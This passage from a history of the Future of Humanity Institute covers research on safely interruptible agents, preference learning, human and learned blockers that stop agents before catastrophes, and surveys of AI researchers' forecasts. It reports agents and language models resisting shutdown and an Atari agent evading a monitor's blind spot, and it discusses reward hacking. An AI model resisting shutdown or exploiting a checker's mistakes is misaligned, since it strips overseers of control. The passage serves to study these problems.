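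Hudson then replaces the reward. For each route, the agent receives what the route would have been worth if it had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 1, going straight and accepting is worth 43, more than any other choice. The agent receives this reward when it chooses and gives no weight to later rewards, so it gains nothing by surviving. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, such an agent performs as well as the original until a request arrives. It still has no reason to avoid damaging the shutdown mechanism if the damage doesn't lower its reward, so engineers would have to make tampering lower the reward at least slightly.

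The philosopher Elliott Thornley has suggested a different kind of indifference, in which an agent compares only outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, so it has no preference for running longer. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this wastes too much of the agent's ability. In his example, pressing a button extends a run from two steps to five, which is long enough to collect an extra coin. An ordinary learner presses it, but an agent trained on Thornley's principle chooses between the short and long runs at random, even if the long run offers far more coins. A defender could answer that the principle is supposed to prevent agents from extending their runs to earn more.

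Thorstad doubts that the problem is serious enough to justify this drawback. An agent with several goals might value human wishes as well as its own survival, and a catastrophe would frustrate many goals an agent could have. An urgent request to stop would also be evidence that something was wrong. He concludes that the usual arguments need further assumptions to show that people would struggle to shut down an AI about to cause a catastrophe. This is a fair criticism of the inference that an agent will resist shutdown because survival is useful to it. His argument is less reassuring about an agent that cares little for people, and the theory alone can't settle how likely developers are to build one.

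"Interruptibility" now has a broader practical meaning, which in the Singapore Consensus includes pausing, redirecting and even reversing an agent's actions. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites Orseau and Armstrong when it calls for standard ways to stop agents. It also recommends that overseers keep track of any tasks an agent has passed to others, because those tasks could keep running after the agent is stopped.

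According to Thorstad's review, tests of language models have found that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that clearer instructions can greatly reduce this. The 2016 theorems don't apply directly to such systems. The results for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume finitely many states and endless exploration, while a language model constantly processes text it has never seen. Developers also commonly train these models with methods that adjust the policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods are safely interruptible, and A2C, which is one of them, learned to press the button.

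Interruption also works differently for a language model. In the 2016 scheme, the operator overrides the agent's action, and the concern is what the agent learns from repeated overrides. A language model usually doesn't change its parameters while it works on a task, and a shutdown request often reaches it as text that it has to interpret. It may resist the first request it ever receives because of how it understands its task, which is closer to Yudkowsky's objection than to the warehouse robot example. The 2016 result is more relevant to training. If developers stopped a model partway through a task and scored the run as a failure, they could teach it to avoid being stopped.

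## Machine learning research at the institute and its exchange with DeepMind

The interruptibility paper was the best-known product of a small programme of machine learning research at FHI. Owain Evans led much of the rest. His doctorate was in philosophy, though he lists a machine learning specialist as one of his two supervisors. Between 2015 and 2017 he and his collaborators wrote four papers on how AI systems could learn from people or under their supervision. All four list the same FLI grant number, evidently for the grant Evans shared with Andreas Stuhlmüller of Stanford. The group used open-source software and Oxford's shared computers, and interns and co-authors elsewhere did much of the work.

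The Future of Humanity Institute's interns in 2016 included David Krueger, David Abel and John Salvatier, although the institute described Krueger as an outside consultant in its annual review. William Saunders, Girish Sastry and Neal Jean followed in 2017. Krueger, Abel and Saunders were each first author on one of the four papers. In its advertisement, the institute asked for a background in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or a related field, and offered each intern a specific project. The internship programme ran until 2020, when a visiting fellowship replaced it.

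The work reached mainstream computer science conferences. Evans's first paper appeared at the main conference of AAAI, a leading AI society, in 2016. The next two, which describe preliminary work, were workshop papers at NIPS, a large machine learning conference. The fourth appeared at a conference on autonomous agents. Jan Leike won the best student paper prize at the 2016 conference that also accepted the interruptibility paper. FHI deserves little credit for the prize-winning paper, since Leike and his co-authors had released it in February, while he was finishing his doctorate.

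### Meetings with DeepMind and a colloquium in Berkeley

According to FHI, its researchers met with DeepMind's every week to discuss technical AI safety, and the two groups held monthly seminars, alternating between Oxford and London. At the second seminar, in the third quarter of 2016, Laurent Orseau presented his work on models of agents, and Evans led a discussion of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a theory closely related to the off-switch game. FHI called this seminar the most recent one in its review of the year, so they may not have been held every month. The seminars continued into 2017, when Evans presented his work on human intervention at one of them.

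The two groups also planned joint research. Armstrong and Orseau worked on a sequel to the interruptibility paper, about agents that cannot explore fully because they are interrupted. Leike and Orseau studied what they called the Jekyll-and-Hyde problem, which the Future of Humanity Institute describes as how different learning algorithms react when their reward function changes. FHI benefited from regular access to people who built learning systems, although Leike soon left to join DeepMind.

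FHI's largest technical event of the period was a colloquium it ran with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) at MIRI's Berkeley offices from 27 May to 17 June 2016. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* gives the programme, which had four themes: how to make AI systems understandable, how to make them fail safely, how to specify what people want, and how agents affect one another. Stuart Russell gave the opening talk and Dylan Hadfield-Menell presented the off-switch game. Armstrong spoke about designing AI systems that have little effect on the world, and Leike about agents in unknown environments.

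More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended at some point during the 22 days, but on average only 15 were present. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that the workshop on specifying preferences attracted the most excitement. Evans, Armstrong and Krueger also helped other participants build safety tests for OpenAI's Gym, a free collection of tasks for learning agents. Some attendees wanted more structure, and the organisers decided a future event should be shorter and more focused.

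### Learning what people want from imperfect behaviour

People find it hard to write down everything they want from a machine. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine instead observes what people do and infers which rewards would explain it. This requires an assumption about how behaviour relates to preferences, usually that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) objected that people's mistakes follow patterns. For example, someone who smokes every day may wish to quit. A system that assumes mistakes are random could accurately predict when this person will next smoke and still be wrong about what they value.

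Their main example is Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café but ends up in a donut store. Suppose a donut is worth 6 to her and a meal at the café is worth 10. She discounts delayed rewards *hyperbolically*, which here means dividing a reward by 1 plus the number of steps until she gets it. The donut store is three steps from her starting point, and the café is one step further along the same road.

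| Where Alice is | Value of the donut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 | 10 ÷ 5 = 2 |
| At the door of the donut store | 6 ÷ 1 = 6 | 10 ÷ 2 = 5 |

At the start she prefers the café, but at the door of the donut store she gives in.

Suppose a naive learner assumes that people choose what they prefer 80% of the time, and starts by thinking Alice is equally likely to prefer either place. Each donut she eats multiplies the odds that she prefers donuts by four, and each meal at the café divides them by four. If she eats donuts twice and goes to the café once, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of donuts. After thirty meals in the same proportion they are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, so more data has made the learner almost certain that Alice prefers donuts, which is false.

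Evans and his colleagues instead had their program consider many possible people, who differed in their preferences, their beliefs, how steeply they discounted the future and how often they made random mistakes. Some, like Alice, were naive and didn't foresee their own lapses, while others were "sophisticated" and did. Beth, who is sophisticated and has the same preferences as Alice, knows that on the direct road she would end up with a donut, worth 1.5 to her at the start. A detour that reaches the café in five steps is worth 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7, so she takes it. A program that allows only for random mistakes would count her longer walk as one, although it is good evidence that she wants the café.

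They modeled each possible person as a short program that chooses an action by predicting its own later choices. The naive version predicts those choices as if tomorrow's temptations will still be as distant as they are today. The sophisticated version resets the delay to zero, because a temptation will be immediate when it comes. The computer then infers which programs most likely produced a person's actions. Evans also worked on an online textbook about this approach, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, which was nearly complete by the end of 2016.

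In one test, an agent ate donuts twice and took the detour to the café once. The program calculated a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% chose the café. Given the reported margin of 7 percentage points, that result is indistinguishable from an even split, so it only weakly supports the program's answer. It does suggest that people don't judge preferences simply by counting meals.

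In another test, people who knew nothing about the agent's tastes saw a walk like Alice's and explained it in their own words. They mentioned temptation less often than other causes, such as not knowing that a closer donut store was open, or liking the second store's donuts better. Alice's walk alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The program's answer depends on which kinds of mistake its designers thought to include. Evans and his colleagues could check that answer only against the opinions of other people, who may share Alice's biases, and they wanted a better standard.

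The assumption they criticised is still common. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act approximately optimally, which is not true of someone still learning a task. They prove that a machine can reliably infer such a person's preferences in some settings, but that no method can guarantee this in others.

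### Blocking an agent before it does harm

Even an agent with the right reward can do damage while it learns. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to avoid a dangerous action only after trying it or a similar one. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) proposed a program that sits between the agent and the world and lets a person change what the agent observes, which of its actions take effect and what reward it receives.

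The person doesn't need to know anything about how the agent works, so the same program can supervise any learning algorithm. The drawback is that the agent can't make useful queries, and the person can't fit the advice to what the agent has already learned.

For example, if an agent crossing a grid tries to step into a pit of lava, the person blocks the move, keeps the agent where it is and gives it a reward of −200 or less. Nobody tells the agent that a person intervened. The person wants the agent to learn to avoid the blocked action, whereas Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents to learn nothing from being stopped.

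Abel and his colleagues also worked out which actions a person with imperfect knowledge could safely block. Suppose the person's estimate of each action's value is off by at most 1, and the program blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2 below the highest. The best action is never blocked, because its estimate is at most 1 too low and any other action's estimate is at most 1 too high. The actions that remain are at most 4 worse than the best. The researchers state this limit for the agent's behaviour as a whole, but their proof covers one action at a time, and an agent that chose an action 4 worse than the best at every step could lose much more than 4 overall.

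Their experiments involved no people. In a simple version of the video game Pong, a program blocked any move that would break a speed limit. After 400,000 actions, an agent without this blocking had learned to perform almost as well as one with it, but its total reward over the whole run was about five times worse. The experiments showed that blocking need not disrupt learning, but they did not show how much work it would be for a person.

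Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, measured that work. Their method has a period of human supervision, after which a second AI system takes over:

1. A person watches every frame as a new agent plays a slowed-down game. If the agent is about to do something catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe action and the agent receives a penalty.
2. The computer records every situation, the agent's proposed action and whether the person blocked it. The researchers use these records to train a neural network, the Blocker, to make the same decisions. They set it to block an action even on slight suspicion, because a missed catastrophe is much worse than a needless interruption.
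3. The person leaves and the game runs at full speed for 12 to 24 hours. The Blocker watches the agent throughout and never stops.

Saunders and Sastry used three Atari games and decided what would count as a catastrophe in each. They chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the game. They acted as overseers themselves, for about four and a half hours per game.

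| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent's paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, they died on average once every 200 frames. The Blocker made deaths fifty times rarer, but agents still died once every 10,000 frames.

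Saunders and his colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them, which greatly reduced the number but never stopped the agents from causing them. In Pong, even a trained agent under the Blocker's protection attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 games. When the researchers removed only the randomness in its choices, it made more attempts, but when they also switched off its learning, the attempts stopped. They concluded that as the agent learned to avoid the danger, it had fewer reminders of how bad the danger was, so it forgot and had to find out again.

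The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it hadn't been trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. Road Runner was harder because an agent can earn more by dying at the right moment, which lets it repeat part of the first level, where it scores more easily than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it, and the Blocker failed to detect the danger.

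The agent deceived the Blocker unknowingly. It tried many behaviours, and training reinforced those that scored well, including one that the Blocker happened to miss. A few human labelling errors among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames had removed most of its protection. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and trained the Blocker again, which reduced the death rate by a factor of twenty.

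### Why careful agents cost more to supervise

The time a person must spend watching is the time needed to judge each frame, multiplied by the number of frames per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong this was

0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 ≈ 16,000 seconds

or about four and a half hours. It was so short because the untrained agent blundered constantly. A trained agent attempts a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. If the researchers had started with an agent that careful, the same calculation would give 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of watching without a break.

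Saunders and his colleagues estimated that someone would need to watch the agent for at least a year in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms. They concluded that their method would not scale to more complex environments. They suggested having agents look for catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them, or calling the person only when the agent enters unfamiliar territory.

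Later researchers mostly developed the method for robots. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) credits Saunders and colleagues with training agents "without a single catastrophe", which is true of only two of their three games. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) cites both of the FHI papers on intervention. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), most such systems still need a person to watch the robot, decide when to step in, and correct it. It proposes giving these jobs to a second learning system, with a person as a last resort. The second system is similar to the Blocker but keeps learning alongside the robot, which gives it a chance to keep up with new behaviour.

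### Paying to see the reward

Providing an agent with rewards also takes human attention, and sometimes money. In a clinical trial, for instance, the reward might be the result of an expensive medical test. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented in 2016, studies an agent that sees its reward only if it pays a fee. Rewards it doesn't see still count towards its total, so it has to decide when the information is worth the fee.

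The simplest case is a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between machines with unknown average payouts. If the number of rounds is fixed, the agent should pay to see its payouts for a while and then stop for good. Once it declines to see a payout, it starts the next round knowing no more than before and with less time to use anything it might learn.

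The difficulty is deciding when to stop exploring. Suppose one machine is known to pay out 60% of the time, and another has paid out on four of eight tries. One more win would raise the second machine's record to five out of nine, or 56%, and the agent would still choose the first. An agent that considers only the next observation will therefore see no value in trying the second machine again. But three wins in a row would raise that machine's record to 64% and change the agent's choice. If the second machine really pays out 70% of the time and 10,000 rounds remain, an agent that stops exploring now would win about 1,000 fewer times.

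Krueger and colleagues proposed that the agent estimate how many observations it would take to change its choice, and keep paying for observations while the total cost of that many is small compared with the expected loss from choosing now. In tests with a low and a high fee, this rule did not quite beat the best alternative at either fee, but it was more reliable across both.

They also considered a long corridor that splits in two at the end. The agent has to walk down the corridor whatever it decides, so the rewards there can't affect its choice, and it should pay to see only the two rewards at the end. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) added the opposite case, in which the fork comes early. All the rewards after the fork then matter to the choice, so the agent should pay to see every one of them.

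Leike, another co-author of the 2016 paper, was developing a more general theory of exploration. His prize-winning paper, *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), is about an agent that gives a probability to every environment it might be in. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks one environment at random according to these probabilities, acts for a time as if it were real, and updates the probabilities from what happens. The paper proves that the gap between this agent's expected reward and the best possible one shrinks to zero on average. His doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives some intuition for this. If the agent picks an environment close enough to the truth, it acts well and earns more than the overly pessimistic environments predict, so it lowers their probabilities.

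In *Exploration Potential*, Leike (2016) then asked how much exploration is enough. For each environment the agent still considers possible, he takes the best policy and compares the reward it would actually get there with the reward the agent expects it to get. Exploration potential is the average size of this difference, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each environment.

For example, suppose an agent knows that one machine pays 0.5 per round and thinks the other is equally likely to be one that pays 0.8 or one that pays 0.2. The agent expects 0.5 from both. If the second machine pays 0.8, the best policy is to play it, and the agent's estimate is wrong by 0.3. If it pays 0.2, the best policy is to play the first machine, and the estimate is correct. The exploration potential is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. Once the agent is 90% sure that the second machine pays 0.8, it expects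 0.74 from that machine, and the exploration potential falls to 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.054.

Leike proved that, under some technical conditions, an agent learns to act optimally exactly when its exploration potential goes to zero. The measure ignores facts that don't matter for reward. For example, if three machines pay 0.6, 0.5 and −1 on average, an agent that explores only to gain information will keep trying the third long after it is clearly bad, while an agent guided by exploration potential will concentrate on finding out which of the first two pays more.

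Leike's theory covers how much an agent must explore, but doesn't limit the harm it may do while exploring. One result, which limits the total reward an agent using Thompson sampling loses while learning, assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes, but Saunders and his colleagues were worried about irreversible ones.

### Were the problems too simple?

This research showed very little about how well the methods would perform in real AI systems. The donut store was a square on a grid, and the catastrophes were harmless events in old video games. A flawless record in Pong is no evidence that a robot would be safe around people, and Krueger and his colleagues warned that their tests were not a rigorous evaluation of their algorithms.

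The researchers mainly wanted to define problems and find where simple solutions fail, and small examples are good for this. Saunders and his colleagues could switch off an agent's learning and count its attempts because Pong is simple and quick to run. Their formula for human time applies outside games. An overseer that learns from examples of accidents will need more supervision as accidents become rarer, and the worst accidents on roads or in hospitals are very rare. The finding about forgetting is less certain to carry over, since it came from one algorithm in one game.

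The most influential research on these questions came from a larger collaboration. While at FHI, Leike worked with OpenAI and DeepMind on what an agent should do when its reward signal becomes sparse or disappears. In June 2017 he co-authored *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour and a neural network learns to predict their judgements. The network then supplies the agent's rewards, so people need to judge only a small part of what it does. AI companies later used this approach to train language models. Like the Blocker and active reinforcement learning, it aims to reduce the amount of human attention an agent needs. The paper came out a month before *Trial without Error*, so it is better seen as a parallel success than as a result of Evans's work.

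Developers who use one AI system to check a language model's actions before they take effect face much the same problem as Saunders and his colleagues did in Road Runner. If training rewards the model for getting past the checker, the model may find the checker's mistakes, even if nobody intended this and the checker did well in earlier tests. However, an Atari agent can't show how cleverly a language model might exploit such mistakes.

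Evans turned to language models. In *AI Safety Research Project Ideas*, he and Armstrong invited students and researchers to work with them, and Evans's topics included making models such as GPT-3 more accurate, reliable and transparent. He now directs Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley. Its 2025 papers include *School of Reward Hacks*, on how language models that learn to cheat at harmless tasks can go on to misbehave in other ways, whereas the Road Runner agent's trick worked only in that game.

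## The survey of AI researchers published in 2017

Alongside his technical research, Owain Evans helped survey hundreds of machine learning researchers about when machines would outperform people and whether that would be good or bad for humanity. The paper's lead author was Katja Grace, who worked at FHI and at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In *FAQ*, a later post on the survey's methods, Grace recalls that the paper was the 16th "most discussed" in the world in 2017.

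FHI had a practical reason to survey AI researchers. People often assumed that nobody who worked in AI was worried about it, and if that was true, the public had good grounds to ignore *Superintelligence*. While writing the book, Bostrom had already tried to find out whether the assumption was correct.

### The earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom

In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and Vincent Müller, a philosopher who also worked at FHI, sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people. The medians in Bostrom's slides came from this survey, and were 2022 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

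In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) explain that they avoided familiar terms like "human-level intelligence" because these annoyed some of the people they wanted to survey. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a "typical human". One expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human was.

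| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% |
| Participants in the AGI conferences at Oxford | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 19% |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% |
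| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 31% |

The AGI conferences were for people who wanted the field to return to building general intelligence. Their attendees supplied 42% of the replies, and gave the earliest dates for human-level AI and the highest chance of harm. The most cited researchers gave a date ten years later for a 50% chance of human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom had also organised or hosted the conferences from which they drew the first two groups, which meant many respondents knew who was running the survey.

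Sceptics may have been less willing to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI and a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 non-respondents and got three more answers. These did not suggest that the majority who never replied expected HLMI later, but three answers are far too few to tell.

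Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to gauge opinion, not to make well-founded predictions. They still concluded that the answers were reason enough to study the impact of superintelligence "before it is too late".

### Etzioni's poll and the reply

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, challenged this evidence in *MIT Technology Review*. He complained that Bostrom relied on opinion surveys for his dates, and he presented a poll of his own. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI had sent the poll's single question in March to 193 of its fellows, senior researchers with a long record in the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% answered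 "never".

Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that few experts considered AI a threat. Stuart Russell had answered "more than 25 years" but considered AI a serious threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone about danger. Someone can believe that a catastrophe is decades away and still want to prevent it, as many people do with climate change. Müller and Bostrom had asked about harm, and more than half of the highly cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome.

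Dafoe and Russell added that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being close. Bostrom had written that he could not predict its arrival date with any precision, and that the survey medians gave too little weight to late arrival.

Dafoe and Russell were right about the inference, and the two sets of dates are consistent. The highly cited researchers had given HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2050, and superintelligence would come later, so most of them would presumably have told Etzioni "more than 25 years" too. But Etzioni's sample was better in one respect, since 80 senior researchers answered him, a response rate of 41%, compared with 29 of the highly cited researchers, a rate of 29%. A quarter of his respondents also rejected the idea of superintelligence altogether. Dafoe and Russell passed over this quickly, remarking that he could just as well have announced that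 75% of experts thought it inevitable.

In his response of 2 November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and maintained that claims about the risk of AI should rest on data. Dafoe and his colleagues had by then collected much better data, which they published the following May.

### How the new survey worked

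*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey by Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe, Evans and Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Yale. They set out to survey everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 researchers in May and June 2016, and 352 (21%) replied. Because the organisers chose whom to invite by publication record, they could not fill the sample with people from their own conferences.

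Grace and her colleagues also tried to keep people's opinions from affecting who replied. The invitation did not reveal the survey's content, the questions took about 12 minutes, and respondents were paid. Afterwards the team compared public information on people who had and had not replied. Those who had not replied had more citations on average (about 4,500 against 2,700) and had been in the field longer (11 years against 9). The team calls these differences small, which seems to understate them. But neither citations nor seniority predicted when someone expected HLMI, so the imbalance probably had little effect on the forecast dates.

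"When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" kept Müller and Bostrom's term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) but defined it much more strictly, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Müller and Bostrom's definition required only a machine that could do most jobs as well as a typical person, so the new survey should have produced later dates even if nobody had changed their mind.

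Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points to estimate that person's probability for every future year, then averaged the curves. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI within 45 years at 90%, 50% and 10%, the average is 50%, so the group's 50% date is 45 years away, although two of the three strongly disagree with it.

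The combined curve gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. The computer scientist Toby Walsh asked an almost identical question in a 2017 survey and got median dates of 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists. This suggests the result was not specific to people who published in machine learning.

### How the question changed the answer

Grace and her colleagues asked some of the respondents instead about the "full automation of labor", the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. These respondents put a 50% chance of this at 122 years away and a 10% chance at 20 years. For machines that could do every task, the forecasts were 45 and 9 years, even though such machines should also be able to do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks.

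Slow adoption cannot explain the difference, because both questions were about what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them, though some respondents may have considered adoption anyway. The answers about their own occupation were just as odd, because AI research is one of the tasks that HLMI would have to do. Respondents from Europe expected an even chance that AI researchers could be automated within 80 years, those from Asia within 109 and those from North America within 124.

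The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found a similar gap in a later round of the survey and asked whether researchers really expected people to have machines that could do everything and then leave them unused for generations. It seems more likely that the researchers had no settled view of the distant future and answered each question separately.

A subtler change of wording also affected the forecasts. Some people named the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, while others gave its probability after 10, 25 and 50 years. Both versions ask about the same probability distribution, but the team's statistical analysis implies that people who named years gave dates about 29% sooner, so that a forecast of 50 years would become about 36. The estimate is rough, but it is relevant to Müller and Bostrom's survey, which asked only for years. Since nobody knew which version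 led to better forecasts, Grace and her colleagues averaged the two.

The paper did not average its forecasts for HLMI and full automation. Its abstract reports both dates, but other people often repeated only the earlier one. In its summary, the Future of Humanity Institute gave only the 45-year figure and warned that expert surveys are not necessarily accurate forecasts. Toby Ord likewise cited only 2061 in an extract from *The Precipice* published in *Nautilus*. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* later recommended combining the answers to both questions and showing how widely they vary. Combining them would have put the 2016 survey's headline date well after 2061.

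The answers also varied greatly by region. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia gave an even chance of HLMI within 30 years, while those who had taken it in North America gave an even chance within 74 years. The medians for China and the United States were 28 and 76 years. Many of the Asian respondents now worked or studied elsewhere, and the paper does not explain the gap. The two regions agreed more closely about the near future, and their forecasts for truck driving, a job that respondents expected machines to take over soon, differed by less than half a year.

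### What researchers thought could go wrong

Respondents assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity. The median probabilities were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one, 20% for a neutral one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an "extremely bad" one, for which the survey's example was human extinction.

The 5% in the 2017 survey is a median, while the 18% for an existential catastrophe in Müller and Bostrom's survey was a mean, which a few very worried people can raise a lot. Even among the most cited researchers in that earlier survey, the mean was only 8%. A few high answers have less effect on the 2017 figure, because at least half of the respondents had to give 5% or more.

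The survey also included part of an argument by Russell that highly advanced AI might be dangerous. About 70% of respondents thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. However, 63% thought that working on the problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8% thought it was more valuable. Many respondents therefore sympathised with the old objection that FHI's work was too early. Still, 48% wanted society to give research on reducing the risks of AI a higher priority, while 12% wanted a lower one.

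Most respondents also did not accept that HLMI would quickly lead to something far more powerful. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would vastly outperform people at every task within two years of HLMI. Half thought the argument for such an "intelligence explosion" was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right.

FHI, FLI and Open Philanthropy had all supported the survey, and people who shared their concerns may have been more likely to reply. Grace used answers from 2023 to test whether this explained the result. Among people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of machines smarter than humans, the median chance given for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was also 5%. Replies from people who were already worried therefore cannot account for the result, though people who had barely considered the question may not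 have had much basis for their answers.

### The forecasts against events

Grace and her colleagues acknowledged that experts might be bad at forecasting AI progress. In a long study of political forecasting, experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. Grace and her colleagues hoped AI would be easier to forecast, because progress in many technologies is fairly regular over long periods and the average of many guesses is usually more accurate than a single guess. They also asked about 32 narrower milestones. Respondents expected 20 of these to be reached within ten years, soon enough for later readers to check the forecasts.

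Those ten years have now passed. The table compares five of the milestones with what happened.

| Milestone | Year for a 50% chance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee | 2022 | No robot had done this by 2022 |
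| Write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 |
| Beat professional game testers at all Atari games | 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on a standard set of 57 games in 2020 |
| Write a school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had earned the top grade in an American school history exam that includes essays |

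The poker forecast was almost exactly right. AI reached the Atari milestone about five years earlier than forecast, and the code and essay milestones about three years earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), another survey of machine learning researchers, cites the papers on Agent57 and the poker system.

Some of these count as successes only on a generous reading. Pluribus never entered the World Series of Poker. The Python question described a system given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting, whereas Codex had learned from an enormous amount of public code, which must have included many sorting programs.

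The 2034 forecast for Go was for a system that could beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. DeepMind's AlphaGo had already beaten the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, shortly before the survey, but with far more practice. By the survey's estimates, AlphaGo had played about 100 million games against itself, while Lee had played about 50,000. AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 successor, still needed millions.

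If the researchers' probabilities were accurate, about half of the milestones should arrive before the year by which the researchers gave each a 50% chance of arriving. Four of these five did, which suggests that the researchers were somewhat too cautious about software. The late one needed a robot with skilful hands. But five milestones are a small and selective sample, and large language models were responsible for two of the four early ones, so one unexpected advance may explain both errors. As few as 24 people answered each of these questions. A fair test would judge all 32 milestones by criteria fixed in advance.

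### The rounds of 2022, 2023 and 2024

AI Impacts repeated the survey three times with almost identical questions. The 2022 results appeared in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), and the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes that round in detail.

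| Survey taken in | Respondents | Response rate | Year for a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | Not stated | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The date barely moved in the first six years, then came forward by twelve years in little more than a year. AI Impacts had expanded the survey in 2023 from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers, so the expansion cannot explain much of the change. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two rounds is a more plausible reason, because people who had doubted that machines would soon write essays or code could now see them do it.

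The forecast for full automation of labour also moved earlier, from about 2138 in the 2016 survey to 2098 in the latest one, but it was still 56 years later than the forecast for HLMI. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey remain unsure what explains the gap, although the different definitions and wording probably contribute.

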